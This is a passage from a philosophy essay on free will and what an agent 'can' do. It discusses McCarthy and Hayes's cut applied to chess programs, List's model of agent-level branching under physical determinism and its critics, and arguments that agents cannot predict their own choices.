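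Several writers have arrived at designs much like the one in McCarthy's deterministic theory. In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher (2006) tries to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with our impressions of ourselves. McCarthy reports that Drescher's "choice system" corresponds closely to McCarthy's own theory, and that Drescher had earlier contrasted rules that lead straight from a situation to an act with systems that predict and value results. Some writers on decision theory describe could/would/should agents, which list what they could do, estimate what would follow, and infer what they should do. Yudkowsky's "reachable" label is an account of "could" in this sense.

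The chess program generates its legal moves, perhaps thirty of them, and drops most after a brief look, leaving the knight capture, the bishop retreat and the pawn push. At this stage the retreat is an entry on a list, and "could" may refer to either the long list of legal moves or the short list of those left. On McAllester's reading, which uses the long list, the program could make any legal move. McCarthy observes that people also talk as if only the short list counted, when they say of an act with obviously bad results that they could do it but "really can't". An International Master who commented on *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* recalled telling McAllester that his own short list usually held only two or three moves, which McAllester couldn't believe.

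Next the program evaluates each candidate. For the retreat, it copies the position, plays the move on the copy and searches the opponent's replies. It holds the position fixed and sets the move directly, without working out what would have caused it to retreat. The cause might have been different code or a different position, but then the program would be evaluating a retreat in some other game. In effect the program applies McCarthy and Hayes's cut to itself, because its model includes the board and the opponent but not the procedure that is about to select the capture. It treats only the current move this way. Deeper in the search, it assumes that it will play whichever move scores best, so it predicts its own later moves much as it predicts its opponent's.

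Finally, the program selects a move by comparing scores. The retreat's 0.2 is lower than the capture's 0.6. The 0.2 may be only an upper bound, because many chess programs abandon a move once they find a single reply that makes it worse than the best move found so far. The program then plays the capture, having used the retreat at every stage of the decision without playing it.

McCarthy points out that human players also think about their moves as a set, which ordinary chess programs do not. A "cramped" position has few moves that are not disastrous, and good players try to cramp their opponents. He suggests that one situation is at least as free as another if every result achievable by a single act in the second is also achievable by a single act in the first. Someone who drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home is keeping an option she may never use.

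### Thermostats, labels and phobias

The cut gives abilities to very simple things. If we disconnect a thermostat from its boiler and keep the boiler on, the house eventually reaches 35 degrees. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition, a thermostat set to 20 can therefore overheat the house. Any component with an output will have such abilities, so we cannot use the definition alone to identify which things make choices.

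McCarthy can accept this, because ability is only the external aspect. Having options also takes a model of one's own acts, and a thermostat has no models of itself turning the boiler on or leaving it off. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, holds that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct if done conservatively. But even a thermostat that believes the room is cold goes straight from that belief to switching on the boiler. Similarly, an animal that blinks protects its eye without weighing alternatives, whereas one that decides whether to push through thorny bushes may weigh them.

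McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes compare alternatives. The ape pushes a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf, and a baffle deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. With one baffle, the ape could learn which push goes with which setting. With six baffles, there are 64 settings. If an ape trained on 32 of them got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it could follow the prize's fall in its mind. However, an ape might succeed by imagining only the left push, and pushing right whenever the left push would feed its rival. It would still be using an alternative, but in a very limited way.

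A different worry is that Yudkowsky's label "reachable" means "able to be reached", so it seems to contain the "can" it is supposed to explain. Most states get the label through a harmless rule, under which a state is reachable if some act leads to it from a state that already has the label. But the rule has to start from the program's basic acts, which have the label from the outset.

A defender can reply that the label's name doesn't matter, since the search would run exactly as before if we renamed it "green". It is a label for possibility because the program builds plans only from acts with that label, and its machinery would carry out any such act it selected. This seems right, but the second condition is a counterfactual about acts that the program will mostly never select. We would test it by cutting the program's output line and sending the signal for a bishop retreat ourselves. The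 label can also be wrong, as when a program with a bug labels castling as reachable after its king has moved. Castling would still be illegal, whatever the search did. So the label explains why the program treats the retreat as open, but we need the output-line test, or something like it, to tell whether the program is right.

The cut still relies on a notion of possibility, since someone has to decide which signals may appear on the free line. Suppose the wire to the door can carry a 1, but the controller's circuits can only produce a 0, whatever its code. We might not want to say that the controller can open the door, but under McCarthy and Hayes's definition, it can if a 1 is among the signals we allow. If we instead cut between the controller's code and its circuits, no instruction from the code would produce a 1, so the controller could not open the door.

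Where we make the cut matters even more for people. If we cut at the joints, so that any movement of the limbs is a free input, we can ask whether a man would fit through a hole. But he can then also jump over a building, because some movement of his joints would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals enter the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can't make the jump. He can still ride a unicycle without having learned to, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes then imagine an "organ of will", which sends decisions to the part of the brain that holds his knowledge and tries to carry out those decisions. With the cut there, he can't dial the President's private number if he doesn't know it, although he can dial that string of digits.

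A locked muscle therefore removes the option of raising an arm if we cut at the nerves, but not if we cut at the joints and set the arm's movement by hand. It is harder to say where a phobia acts. If we cut at the organ of will, a woman with a fear of spiders can't touch one if the fear blocks the path from her decision to her hand. She can if the fear works by shaping her decision, because the cut overrides it. Many philosophers follow Keith Lehrer in thinking that someone with a severe phobia can't even will to touch a spider. Schwarz is not convinced, because he takes a phobia to be a kind of fear, which makes the act extremely unattractive but leaves it available.

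McCarthy and Hayes reply that nobody should look for a single best notion of "can", since people use all of these. They consider increasingly narrow notions and call the last one, on which a person can do only what she actually does, superfluous. A supporter of the consequence argument will answer that a notion superfluous for planning may still be the one that matters for freedom. She would then have to explain why the narrowest notion is the relevant one, and McCarthy and Hayes have at least shown that it is useless to someone who is still deciding what to do.

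A decision-maker has good reason to put the cut where deliberation ends, because whatever comes later, such as her muscles or a bolt on the door, limits what her decision would achieve. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) defines ability along these lines. An agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some possible variation of her beliefs and desires would lead to it. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she decides, but a hiker at a junction can go left or right. The definition gives the right result for the locked muscle. The phobia remains a hard case because Schwarz leaves vague which variations count as possible, and he asks whether wanting to touch the spider is one of them.

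A more radical objection is that the division into agents and surroundings is arbitrary. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people. The other groups all the heads into one machine and all the bodies into another, so it reaches different conclusions about what each thing can do. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that the heads will stop interacting with each other after the meeting.

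McCarthy and Hayes support him with a counting argument that most machines cannot be split into two parts that exchange only a few signals. A machine with 100 states can follow any of 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, transition rules. In the extreme case where the parts exchange no signals, two ten-state machines can follow only 10²⁰ rules between them. Even allowing for every way of matching the 100 states to pairs of smaller states, fewer than one rule in 10²² splits in this way. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that a machine that does split will very rarely split in a second way, so our usual division of the world into people and things is almost certainly "unique, objective and usually preferred".

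They only sketch the argument, and it shows less than this. A machine made of three independent parts can be split in two in three ways, depending on which part we separate from the others, so a machine with one split may well have more. All these splits keep the same basic parts intact, which partly helps the first Martian's case. More importantly, the argument is about the boundary between one person or thing and another, not about where to draw boundaries inside a person. It supports the claim that Ada is a real unit with real effects on the cinema, but it can't settle whether a phobia removes one of her options.

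### Descriptions the agent can use

Even with the cut in the right place, an agent has to describe her acts to herself, and a bad description can ruin her decision. Decision theory tells her to choose the option with the highest expected utility. In one standard version, the expected utility of an option X is

EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O | X),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the value she places on an outcome, and Cr(O | X) is her credence, or degree of belief, that O will happen given that she does X.

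Schwarz imagines someone who finds a blueberry shrub but suspects that its berries are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose her credence in poison is 0.9, and she values eating a blueberry at 10, being poisoned at −100 and going without at 0. If we describe her option as "eat a blueberry", her credence in being poisoned, given that option, is close to zero. The expected utility is then about 10, so according to the theory she should eat. If we describe it as "eat a berry from this shrub", the expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89, and the theory gives the sensible result that she should leave it alone. The first description fails because it includes something she is unsure of, that the berry is a blueberry.

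An act may not be an option even if the agent is certain that she can perform it as described. Suppose she has two berries in front of her and knows that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. She may be certain that she can eat the blueberry, since some decision available to her would lead to it, but she can't become certain that she *will* eat it just by deciding. Schwarz therefore considers a stricter condition, Deliberational Certainty, on which something is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by deciding.

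Other descriptions contain too little information. "Eat something" does not distinguish eating a berry from eating a cracker. Schwarz therefore also requires that every act the agent can perform correspond to some option, and that no option entail another. A vague description can also mislead. Suppose somebody will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them on purpose, so you decide to keep them open. If they did close, it would probably be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. But if you decided to close them, you would be punished.

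The two demands conflict. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman aims at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different joint positions. Each position must count as a separate option. But he doesn't know the angles of his joints, and any description he could be certain of fits a great many positions.

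Some philosophers respond that our options are decisions or attempts rather than outward acts. You can't be certain that your arm will rise, because your muscles may have just stopped working, but you can still decide to raise it. This response does not resolve the marksman's case. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of forces in his joints, and that decision were among his options, he would be irrational, according to the theory, for failing to win. People can also be unsure what they have decided.

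Jeffrey suggested treating an option as a gamble. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. This allows for failure, but it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from or how they should change when the robot learns that the floor is slippery.

Schwarz's solution is to give the agent "virtual" options. Suppose a designer adds the tags X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on to a robot's database and has the robot choose among them. When it chooses X₂, current flows down a certain wire, which normally raises its left arm. In the robot's logic, X₂ is independent of every claim about the world, so it does not mean "raise the left arm" or "send the current". The robot connects the tags to events in the world through probabilities. It may give its arm a 90% chance of rising if it chooses X₂, but a much lower chance if it is also next to a wall that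 would block the arm. It can learn these probabilities by trying the tags and recording what happens.

This satisfies both demands. Each of thousands of postures can have its own tag, even though no tag describes a posture. The robot can also be certain that it has chosen X₂ without ruling out a wall or a broken motor, because X₂ carries no information about either. It can now derive Jeffrey's gambles from what it has learned about each tag. Schwarz thinks people work in roughly this way, but he doesn't propose to fill decision tables with meaningless symbols, since a description like "Eat a berry from this shrub" is usually close enough.

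An agent can have a virtual option that it can't choose if something interferes with the decision itself. Suppose a demon watches your brain and will strike you down if it sees that you are about to decide to turn left. You still have a tag for turning left, but you can't choose it. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. If Lehrer is right about phobias, the restriction also excludes people with severe phobias, because a severe phobia blocks a decision just as the demon does.

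In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz calls the robot's acts of will fictions because, from the robot's own perspective, they have effects but no causes and are always available, and no real event is like that. He suggests that the best we can do may be to play along with them. But this fiction covers much less than choice as a whole. The wires and arms are real, and different currents really do produce different movements. An engineer who doubts that the robot could have raised its right arm can send current down another wire and see whether the arm goes up.

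## How a coarser description adds possibilities

McCarthy and Hayes give an agent options by treating her output as if it were disconnected from its causes. A critic can object that Ada's output stays connected to its causes when she decides, so the options exist only in a hypothetical experiment. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, finds alternatives while leaving every cause in place, by describing the agent and her surroundings in less detail.

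List wants it to be possible, with no "if" attached, that Ada orders coffee. This is harder to reconcile with determinism than the view of many compatibilists, who take "Ada can order coffee" to mean that she would succeed if she tried. Determinism does not threaten that conditional, but List thinks it is too weak. A woman with an obsession so deep that she can never try anything else might still succeed if she did try. He also adapts a logical test from Lehrer. Suppose that Ada does not try to order coffee, and that if she does not try, she cannot order it. It follows that she cannot order coffee, but not that she would fail if she tried, so the conditional can't be what "can" means. A newer proposal replaces the conditional with a general disposition, but a pianist who normally plays a sonata flawlessly and freezes at an audition has the disposition and still can't play the piece there.

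List argues that determinism alone does not rule this out. As a thesis about physics, determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. To conclude that only one act is possible *for the agent*, the incompatibilist must also assume a link between the two kinds of possibility. List built a formal model to show that this assumption can fail.

### One future at one level, two at another

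In the model, a physical history h assigns a microstate h(t) to every time t, and Ω is the set of histories that the laws of physics allow. Determinism means that histories in Ω never branch, so if two histories h and h′ in Ω match at every time up to t, they also match at every later time.

The second ingredient is a map σ from microstates to agent-level states. An agent-level state describes the agent and her visible surroundings using the terms of a theory of human behaviour. It covers facts such as what she believes, what she wants and what is in front of her. Each microstate fixes exactly one agent-level state, so the agent-level state cannot vary unless the microstate varies (supervenience). Several microstates may share an agent-level state (multiple realisability). Applying σ at every time turns a physical history into an agent-level history.

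List can now define possibility for the agent. At time t in history h, it is possible for her to do X if and only if there is some history h′ in Ω such that

σ(h′(s)) = σ(h(s)) at every time s up to t, and she does X in h′.

He defines physical possibility first, by the same rule without σ, and then applies the rule to agent-level histories.

Suppose Ada stands at a café counter at noon, and the laws allow only four microstates, two at noon (1 and 2) and two a minute later (3 and 4). Microstates 1 and 2 differ in the positions of a few ions in her brain, but both realise the agent-level state "thirsty, at the counter". Microstate 1 leads only to 3, in which she orders tea, and microstate 2 leads only to 4, in which she orders coffee.

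| Physical history | Noon | 12:01 | Agent-level history |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 3 | thirsty at the counter, then orders tea |
| h₂ | 2 | 4 | thirsty at the counter, then orders coffee |

Suppose h₁ is the actual history. At noon it is physically impossible for Ada to order coffee, because only h₁ passes through microstate 1 and she doesn't order coffee in h₁. At the agent level it is possible, because h₂ has the same agent-level states as h₁ up to noon and she orders coffee in h₂. The agent-level state at noon therefore has two possible futures, even though each microstate has only one.

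The model proves that determinism at the physical level is consistent with branching at the agent level, but not that human lives branch. Multiple realisability alone does not produce branching. If microstate 2 also led to tea, "thirsty, at the counter" would still have two realisers but only one future. Branching also depends on how much the agent-level state includes. If Ada wanted tea in microstate 1 and coffee in microstate 2, a psychologist would count these as different agent-level states, and the branching would disappear. List therefore needs microstates that agree in everything a psychologist would mention and still lead to different acts.

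List treats this as an empirical matter and names two discoveries that might refute him. One is that physics can explain psychology so completely that scientists stop using psychological descriptions. The other is that psychology is deterministic, so that an agent-level state always fixes the next act. List expects neither, partly because factors such as genes, upbringing and education explain only some of the variation in how people behave. That is weak evidence, since unmeasured psychological causes might explain the rest.

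### Why List does not call it ignorance

List agrees that ordering coffee is impossible relative to Ada's microstate, but he denies that the microstate is the right basis for judging what she can do. That is his reply to a sceptic who says that the table shows only what an observer can infer from "thirsty, at the counter", and that the second future vanishes once the observer learns the microstate. When people ask whether Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they are asking about his capacities as an agent, a question they cannot answer from the full physical history of the world up to the stabbing. Scientists who study behaviour describe people in similar terms, and would explain Ada's order by her thirst, her tastes and the menu. Outside the laboratory, even everyday psychology explains such behaviour better than physics or neuroscience. An observer who learned the microstate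 could predict that Ada would order tea, but would still need the coarser description to explain why Ada would have asked for water if the urn had been broken.

The defence needs three premises that are not in the model. The first is that we should accept as real whatever our best theory of a domain is committed to. The second is that psychological states depend on physical states, but nobody can realistically translate them into physical terms. The third is that our best theories of agency, read literally, imply that agents have more than one possible act. List calls this an indispensability argument in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*.

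List's realism depends on his premise about what to accept as real. Someone who rejected that premise could use the formal model just as List does, and could accept the café table, the independence of psychology and the usefulness of options. They could still hold that theorists credit Ada with two options only because doing so makes sense of her behaviour. List acknowledges this position, which he compares to treating electrons as useful constructions, and says that his naturalism rules it out.

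List compares the model to statistical mechanics, where physicists find chance in the large-scale behaviour of matter whose particles obey deterministic laws. For example, a chart of today's pressure, temperature and wind is compatible with a vast number of arrangements of molecules. Even under deterministic laws, some of these may lead to a storm tomorrow and others to sunshine, so both are possible at the level of the chart. A 30% chance of a storm seems to be more than the forecaster's uncertainty, because about three in ten such days do turn stormy. The comparison therefore helps List answer the charge that coarse-grained possibilities only reflect our ignorance.

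A coarser description also creates a problem for List, because it gives alternatives to things that don't choose, such as storms. A coin in the air has two possible futures if we describe it only as a spinning coin, for the same reason that Ada has two at the counter. List can reply that he has only claimed that alternatives are necessary for free will, not that they are sufficient. In a note he considers an extra condition that David Storrs-Fox suggested to him, that someone is able to do X only if X is possible for her and she would succeed if she tried. Coins and storms don't meet this condition because they don't try. It also excludes winning tonight's lottery from what Ada is able to do, since winning may be compatible with her present state but isn't something she would achieve by trying.

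With this condition added, though, much of what distinguishes Ada from a coin is the conditional about trying, which other compatibilists already had. The branching still matters because it lets List deny that the woman with the obsession has an alternative. Bondi Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, points to another difference that favours List. Forecasters don't ask what options the weather has before they predict it, but anyone predicting which ice cream a customer will buy needs to know which flavours are on sale.

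### Objections from the actual microstate

Gebharter's *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (2020) tries to show that agents cannot act otherwise, given physical determinism and assumptions that List accepts. Its example has three microstates, 0, 1 and 2, and three times. The world stays in whichever microstate it starts in. Microstates 1 and 2 realise the same agent-level state at the first two times but different ones at the third. Microstate 0 realises a different agent-level state from theirs at the start. If microstates 0, 1 and 2 have starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an agent in the shared state has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of ending in the state that microstate 1 realises and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of ending in the one that microstate 2 realises. Up to this point, the example is consistent with List's view.

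Gebharter then objects to the starting probabilities. If determinism is true, the world is in one definite microstate whatever anyone knows, so that microstate should have probability 1 and the others 0. Only one agent-level history then has a probability above zero, whichever of the three microstates is the actual one. He thinks probabilities spread over several microstates could represent only the agent's ignorance. They might explain why she feels free, but List set out to show that she can be free.

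The calculation is correct, but List can accept it. Giving the actual microstate probability 1 amounts to deleting every history that doesn't pass through it, including h₂ in the café example. List's definition keeps h₂ because h₂ obeys the laws and matches the actual history at the agent level. Neither of those facts depends on what anyone knows, so the spread-out probabilities can describe the lawful histories that share an agent-level state rather than anyone's ignorance. Gebharter has shown what follows if we hold the microstate fixed, but he still needs a reason to hold it fixed when we ask what Ada can do.

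Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, turns that step into an explicit principle. List argued in 2019 that van Inwagen's consequence argument makes a category mistake by mixing claims about physics with claims about agents. Birch answers that List also mixes them whenever he asserts that agent-level states supervene on physical ones. Birch therefore treats a world as a pair of histories, one physical and one agent-level, and lets Ψ be the claim that the two fit the map σ. He then adds a bridging principle that one pair is accessible to the agent from another if and only if both its agent-level history is accessible at the agent level and its physical history is physically accessible.

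"Np" now means that it is not possible for the agent, in this extended sense, that p is false. Let p₀ describe the initial physical state of the universe, l the laws of physics, and a what the agent does. Slightly compressed, the argument runs:

1. Necessarily, if p₀, l and Ψ are all true, a is true. This is determinism plus supervenience.
2. N(p₀ → (l → (Ψ → a))), from line 1 by Rule Alpha.
3. Np₀, Nl and NΨ. The past, the laws and the map between levels are fixed.
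4. Na, from lines 2 and 3 by using Rule Beta three times.

Beta is valid here, because if p and "if p then q" are both true at every accessible world, q must be true at every accessible world too. The premise NΨ is new, but List would probably not want to say that Ada can break the connection between her brain and her mind.

The argument depends on the bridging principle that nothing physically impossible is possible for an agent. Since h₂ is not physically accessible from h₁ at noon, the principle rules it out, and so Ada cannot order coffee. Birch admits that a compatibilist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the principle, though he expects many to accept the principle. List would reject it, since he has written that the "can" of agency is not found at the fine-grained level. Birch replies that people apply "can" to physical events all the time. Someone might truly say that she can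 try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating, and a mutation is a physical event. This shows that claims about what people can do may concern physical events, but not that the entire microphysical past limits what they can do.

Birch also objects that List assumes what he needs to prove by *defining* possibility for the agent so that only her agent-level past constrains it. He thinks the framework represents compatibilism formally but gives no argument for it. That seems right about the model taken alone, but Birch assumes the opposite in the same way with the bridging principle. Both build their answer into their rule for accessibility, so the dispute depends on the reasons for each rule.

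Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, argue that List's rule requires a concession he does not acknowledge. Traditional compatibilists admit that they make one. Some hold that a person can be free to do what she would have done only if the past had been different, while others, such as Lewis, say the same about the laws. Cyr and Gilley think List has to join one of these groups, and that he offers no reason why either position should be acceptable. In the café example, he has to give up a fixed past. The history in which Ada orders coffee obeys the same laws, but its microstate at noon is different and so, under determinism, is its earlier physical past. List keeps the agent-level past fixed, so he gives up less than this may suggest, but he still gives up something that many people find obvious.

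Cyr and Gilley illustrate the point with a video game. The player has reached a state that either of two strings of code could realise, and each string leads by fixed steps to a different later state. She thinks she can bring about either later state. If she found out which string was running, they say, she would rightly conclude that she had no genuine alternative. Ada's case is different, because the player is outside the code, which produces its result whatever she presses. Ada's thirst and her weighing of tea against coffee are among the things that microstate 1 realises, so microstate 1 does not lead to tea by bypassing her.

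*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright, 2022) gives a more intuitive reason for holding the microstate fixed. On Friday night a Londoner thinks he could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but he stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of his body were always going to be in London on Saturday. He can't go anywhere without his body, so it seems he couldn't have gone to Manchester.

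List can reply that the atoms "could not" have been elsewhere given the physical past, but that this doesn't settle where the man could have gone given his agent-level past. Wright anticipates this reply and offers a simpler case. A deterministic machine fires atoms at a slit. If an atom passes through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surround, a green light comes on. Because of tiny differences between firings, each light comes on from time to time. Suppose the red light has just come on. By List's definition, the green light could have come on instead, but Wright finds it very hard to believe that this particular atom could have triggered it. He adds that if a detector had measured the atom's velocity after its release, and we knew from past firings that atoms with that velocity pass through, we would not say that the green light could still come on.

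List's model leads to the same conclusion about the detector. A display reading is visible, so it is part of the coarse-grained state, and every lawful history with that reading leads to red. The case without a detector is harder for him. He could say that no theory of agency applies to the machine, so we don't have to describe it coarsely. But then we have reason to accept the coarse description only where a successful theory needs it, and the branching alone doesn't establish what was really possible.

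Wright also accuses List of changing the subject. Decision theorists try to explain what people do, not to show that anyone deserves blame for it. An anthropologist can likewise explain an ancient ritual by its participants' beliefs without justifying the ritual. The options in decision theory may therefore not give people the control that would make blame fair. List answered in correspondence that responsibility is also an agent-level notion, so it should be judged at that level. Wright agrees, but says that our ordinary notion of responsibility might still contain a condition that determinism violates, and that List's argument would be unaffected if it did. This looks like a fair limit on what List has shown about blame. It threatens the reality of options less, because an option could be real without giving us everything that blame requires.

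### How much a theory of behaviour needs

Bondi Knowles accepts the model and agrees that theories of behaviour use some kind of alternative possibilities. But he denies that they use List's kind, which holds all the large-scale facts fixed and no others.

He objects to "only" with the example of a thief choosing between two shiny pieces of metal, one of which is gold. Which piece the thief is free to bend with his teeth depends on the metals' microscopic properties, so those properties seem to help settle his options. List can reasonably answer that softness is a large-scale property, whatever atoms produce it.

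The objection to "all" is stronger. Suppose we want to predict which ice cream Freddy will buy. We start with the flavours on the van, then use his tastes, his parents' instructions and his boldness to narrow them down, ideally to one. By List's definition, Freddy's options are what remains possible once all of this is fixed. But then we have already used the information we needed to compare them, and any option left over makes the prediction less reliable. List would reply that several acts can remain possible while only one is rational. Bondi Knowles grants that this is consistent, but says it shows only that prediction is possible with options left over, while List needs prediction to depend on them. He adds that if someone discovered that psychology has deterministic laws, scientists who study behaviour would try to work them out, whereas on List's view they would have lost an essential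 presupposition of their subject.

Bondi Knowles proposes "gap-agential" possibility, in which we hold the external circumstances fixed down to the last atom but leave a gap where the agent's desires, values, aims and intentions would be. In this sense, Ada can order coffee if the café serves it and she can pay, whatever her tastes are and even if her psychology is deterministic.

He supports the proposal by considering excuses. "Anyone would have done the same in that situation" is a good excuse if the situation consists of external circumstances, because then the act shows nothing about the person. If the situation includes her own character, the excuse means only that anyone exactly like her would have done the same, which does not excuse her. He admits that a gap-agential alternative may not be enough for freedom. A random chemical reaction in outer space could go either way given the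 external circumstances of everyone on Earth, yet nobody here has a choice about it.

The gap resembles McCarthy and Hayes's cut at the "organ of will", since in both cases we keep the surroundings fixed and let the decision vary. The ice-cream case suggests that Bondi Knowles is right about prediction. If he is, the alternatives that theorists of behaviour rely on look more like the products of that cut than like List's branching histories. List might still be able to infer from the success of their theories that options are real, but the options would be of a different kind.

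### Possible acts and endorsed acts

The branching also raises a worry about luck, since if Ada's agent-level history allows both tea and coffee, her ordering tea may look like a fluke. In *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, List and Rabinowicz (2014) answer by extending List's distinction between what is possible and what is rational. They add an endorsement function to the model, which maps the agent's history so far to the set of continuations she endorses. For a rational agent, these may be the ones with the highest expected utility. If Ada prefers tea, she can order either drink but endorses only ordering tea. Her endorsement then connects the act to her, and nothing similar connects a particle to its passing through the left slit rather than the right.

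List and Rabinowicz's main example is Martin Luther, who refused at Worms in 1521 to renounce his criticisms of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett takes this to show that someone can act freely without being able to do otherwise. List and Rabinowicz think that Luther could have recanted, but only by sacrificing his integrity, so he could not have done otherwise *with endorsement*. They conclude that free will may require the agent to have an alternative and to endorse what they actually do, but not to endorse the alternative as well.

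An agent can have alternatives and still be unable to act with endorsement. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her children will live, and both will die if she refuses. She has more than one possible act and plausibly endorses none, so the function assigns her the empty set. Every continuation an agent endorses now may also be one she will later stop endorsing.

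The distinction shows that an act can be one of several possible acts and still be the one the agent favours, but it doesn't explain why she performs it. In the café, Ada has the same preferences in both microstates, so in microstate 2 she orders coffee although she would rather have tea. Whether she acts on her preference depends on a few ions and on nothing that a psychologist would mention. List allows for such cases, because in descriptive theories of choice people sometimes act against their preferences. List and Rabinowicz say that a full defence of free will would also have to show that endorsement plays the right causal role, but they leave that task aside, noting only that a cause need not guarantee its effect. If 99 in every 100 microstates that realise Ada's state led to tea, her preference would plausibly explain her order. But she would then have an alternative only because her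 preference fails to guide her in rare cases, and it is hard to see why her freedom in ordering tea should depend on those cases.

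## Why an agent cannot work out its own choice in advance

In List's café, an observer who knows that the world is in microstate 1 at noon can calculate that Ada will order tea. According to the second step of the fiction answer, Ada can't do this before she acts. There are three separate reasons to believe this. She may be unable to collect such detailed information, a correct forecast may stop being correct once she hears it, or the calculation may take her at least as long as deciding. It matters which reason applies, because a friend or a scientist may not face the same limit as Ada.

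### Measuring oneself

Suppose Ada's memory consists of ten switches and the rest of her is one more switch. If every combination of switches is possible, she has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states, but her memory has only 1,024, so some of her states must leave the same record. For the same reason, no part of a system of independent switches can record the exact state of the whole.

Karl Popper (1950) wanted to show that classical physics limits prediction much as quantum physics does. He argued that a predictor that describes itself completely must also describe the process of describing, and each addition gives it more to describe. He also used Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer certain mathematical questions about its own information. The Gödel argument has little bearing on choices like tea or coffee, since a predictor could skip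 such questions and still forecast what people order.

Ada would also need to know about her surroundings. Ismael points out that however many past events Ada has recorded, Newton's laws still allow something she has not recorded to interfere. To be certain of the future, she would have to know that her list was complete, which she cannot learn from any collection of observations. Relativity adds to the problem, because anything within about 300,000 kilometres of Ada now, the distance light travels in a second, could affect what she does a second from now, and a signal from the edge of that region would reach her only as she acted. Ismael infers that Ada's act need not follow from anything in her own causal past, even if the complete state of the universe fixes it. Ada therefore cannot be certain what she will do, but this is little obstacle to a reliable forecast, because things that far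 away hardly ever affect what people order in cafés.

Not every forecast requires a microstate. Engineers design computers so that stray movements of electrons don't affect the output. The engineer with the chess program's code can therefore foresee the capture without knowing where any atom is.

The program can have its own code too. A programmer can write a text with a blank in it and an instruction to print the text with a quoted copy of itself in the blank, arranged so that the output is the whole program. A program that can print its code can also run it or, as some designs in decision theory do, search for proofs about it. This is consistent with the counting argument because the code is a short list of rules, not a record of every state the machine passes through. So the chess program could store all the information it needs to forecast its move.

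### Announced and sealed forecasts

Ismael's counterpredictive device faces a forecaster who may know everything. In the simplest version, the forecaster announces a number x, either 0 or 1, and the machine reads it and outputs

f(x) = 1 − x.

The announcement x is correct only if x = 1 − x, and the only solution is ½, which the forecaster isn't allowed to announce. If she announces 0, the machine outputs 1, and if she announces 1, it outputs 0. More data or a faster computer would not help her. The argument assumes only that the machine receives the announcement in time, reads it correctly and works as its designer intended.

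A forecast can be correct if it is kept from the machine. Suppose the forecaster announces 0 but writes 1 on a slip of paper that the machine never reads. The machine outputs 1, so the slip is correct. She knew what the machine would output, but telling it would have made her forecast false.

This also explains why the device is consistent with determinism. In the example, the announcement of 0 leads to an output of 1 by a fixed rule, and a contradiction arises only if the announcement must also be true. Izolda Takács argues that the impossibility of an all-knowing predictor shows determinism to be self-contradictory, but determinism doesn't imply that somebody inside the universe can announce the output correctly.

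If the machine instead does whatever is announced, so that f(x) = x, either announcement is correct. Ismael shows both effects with a single oracle that displays its answers. The oracle can't correctly answer "Is the answer about to be displayed 'no'?", but any answer it gives when asked which answer is about to be displayed will be correct. Ismael compares deciding to answering the second question, because whatever a person decides, she has decided that. She then can't learn from the facts which answer to give, so she can give the one whose effects she prefers.

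The physicist David Wolpert proved a much more general result in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and later restated the framework in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on the set U of possible histories of the universe. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, and Y(u) is its yes-or-no conclusion. "Yes" and "no" must each occur in some history. In simplified form, the device can infer a yes-or-no fact if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is it so?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Is it not so?".

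Now suppose the fact is whether the device's own conclusion is yes. The second question becomes "Will your conclusion be no?", and either answer is wrong. Every device therefore has at least one fact that it can't infer. The proof uses no laws of physics, so the result holds in a deterministic universe and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It holds even if the device is given the value it is supposed to predict. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong about prediction even if he was right about determinism. But the theorem establishes only that each device fails on at least one fact, and the same framework allows a device to predict reliably whether the sky will be clear at noon.

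### When the subject works out the forecast

Sealing the slip doesn't help if the subject can work out what is on it. An insurer who refuses to cover a bad driver has announced nothing, but the driver can infer that the insurer expects an accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. The example comes from Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, who built a theorem on cases of this kind. A predictor has to infer a person's choice from some body of information, under these conditions:

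1. The person chooses rationally among at least two acts and is physically capable of each.
2. She values making the prediction false more than the difference between the best and the worst act. If tea is worth 10 to Ada and coffee 7, outwitting the predictor must be worth more than 3.
3. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what it implies about her choice before she has to make it.

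Suppose the information implies that she will choose tea. The third condition means that she works this out, and the second means that she then chooses something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven concluded that determinism can't mean that every act is predictable in principle, though he allowed that we may be able to explain the act afterwards.
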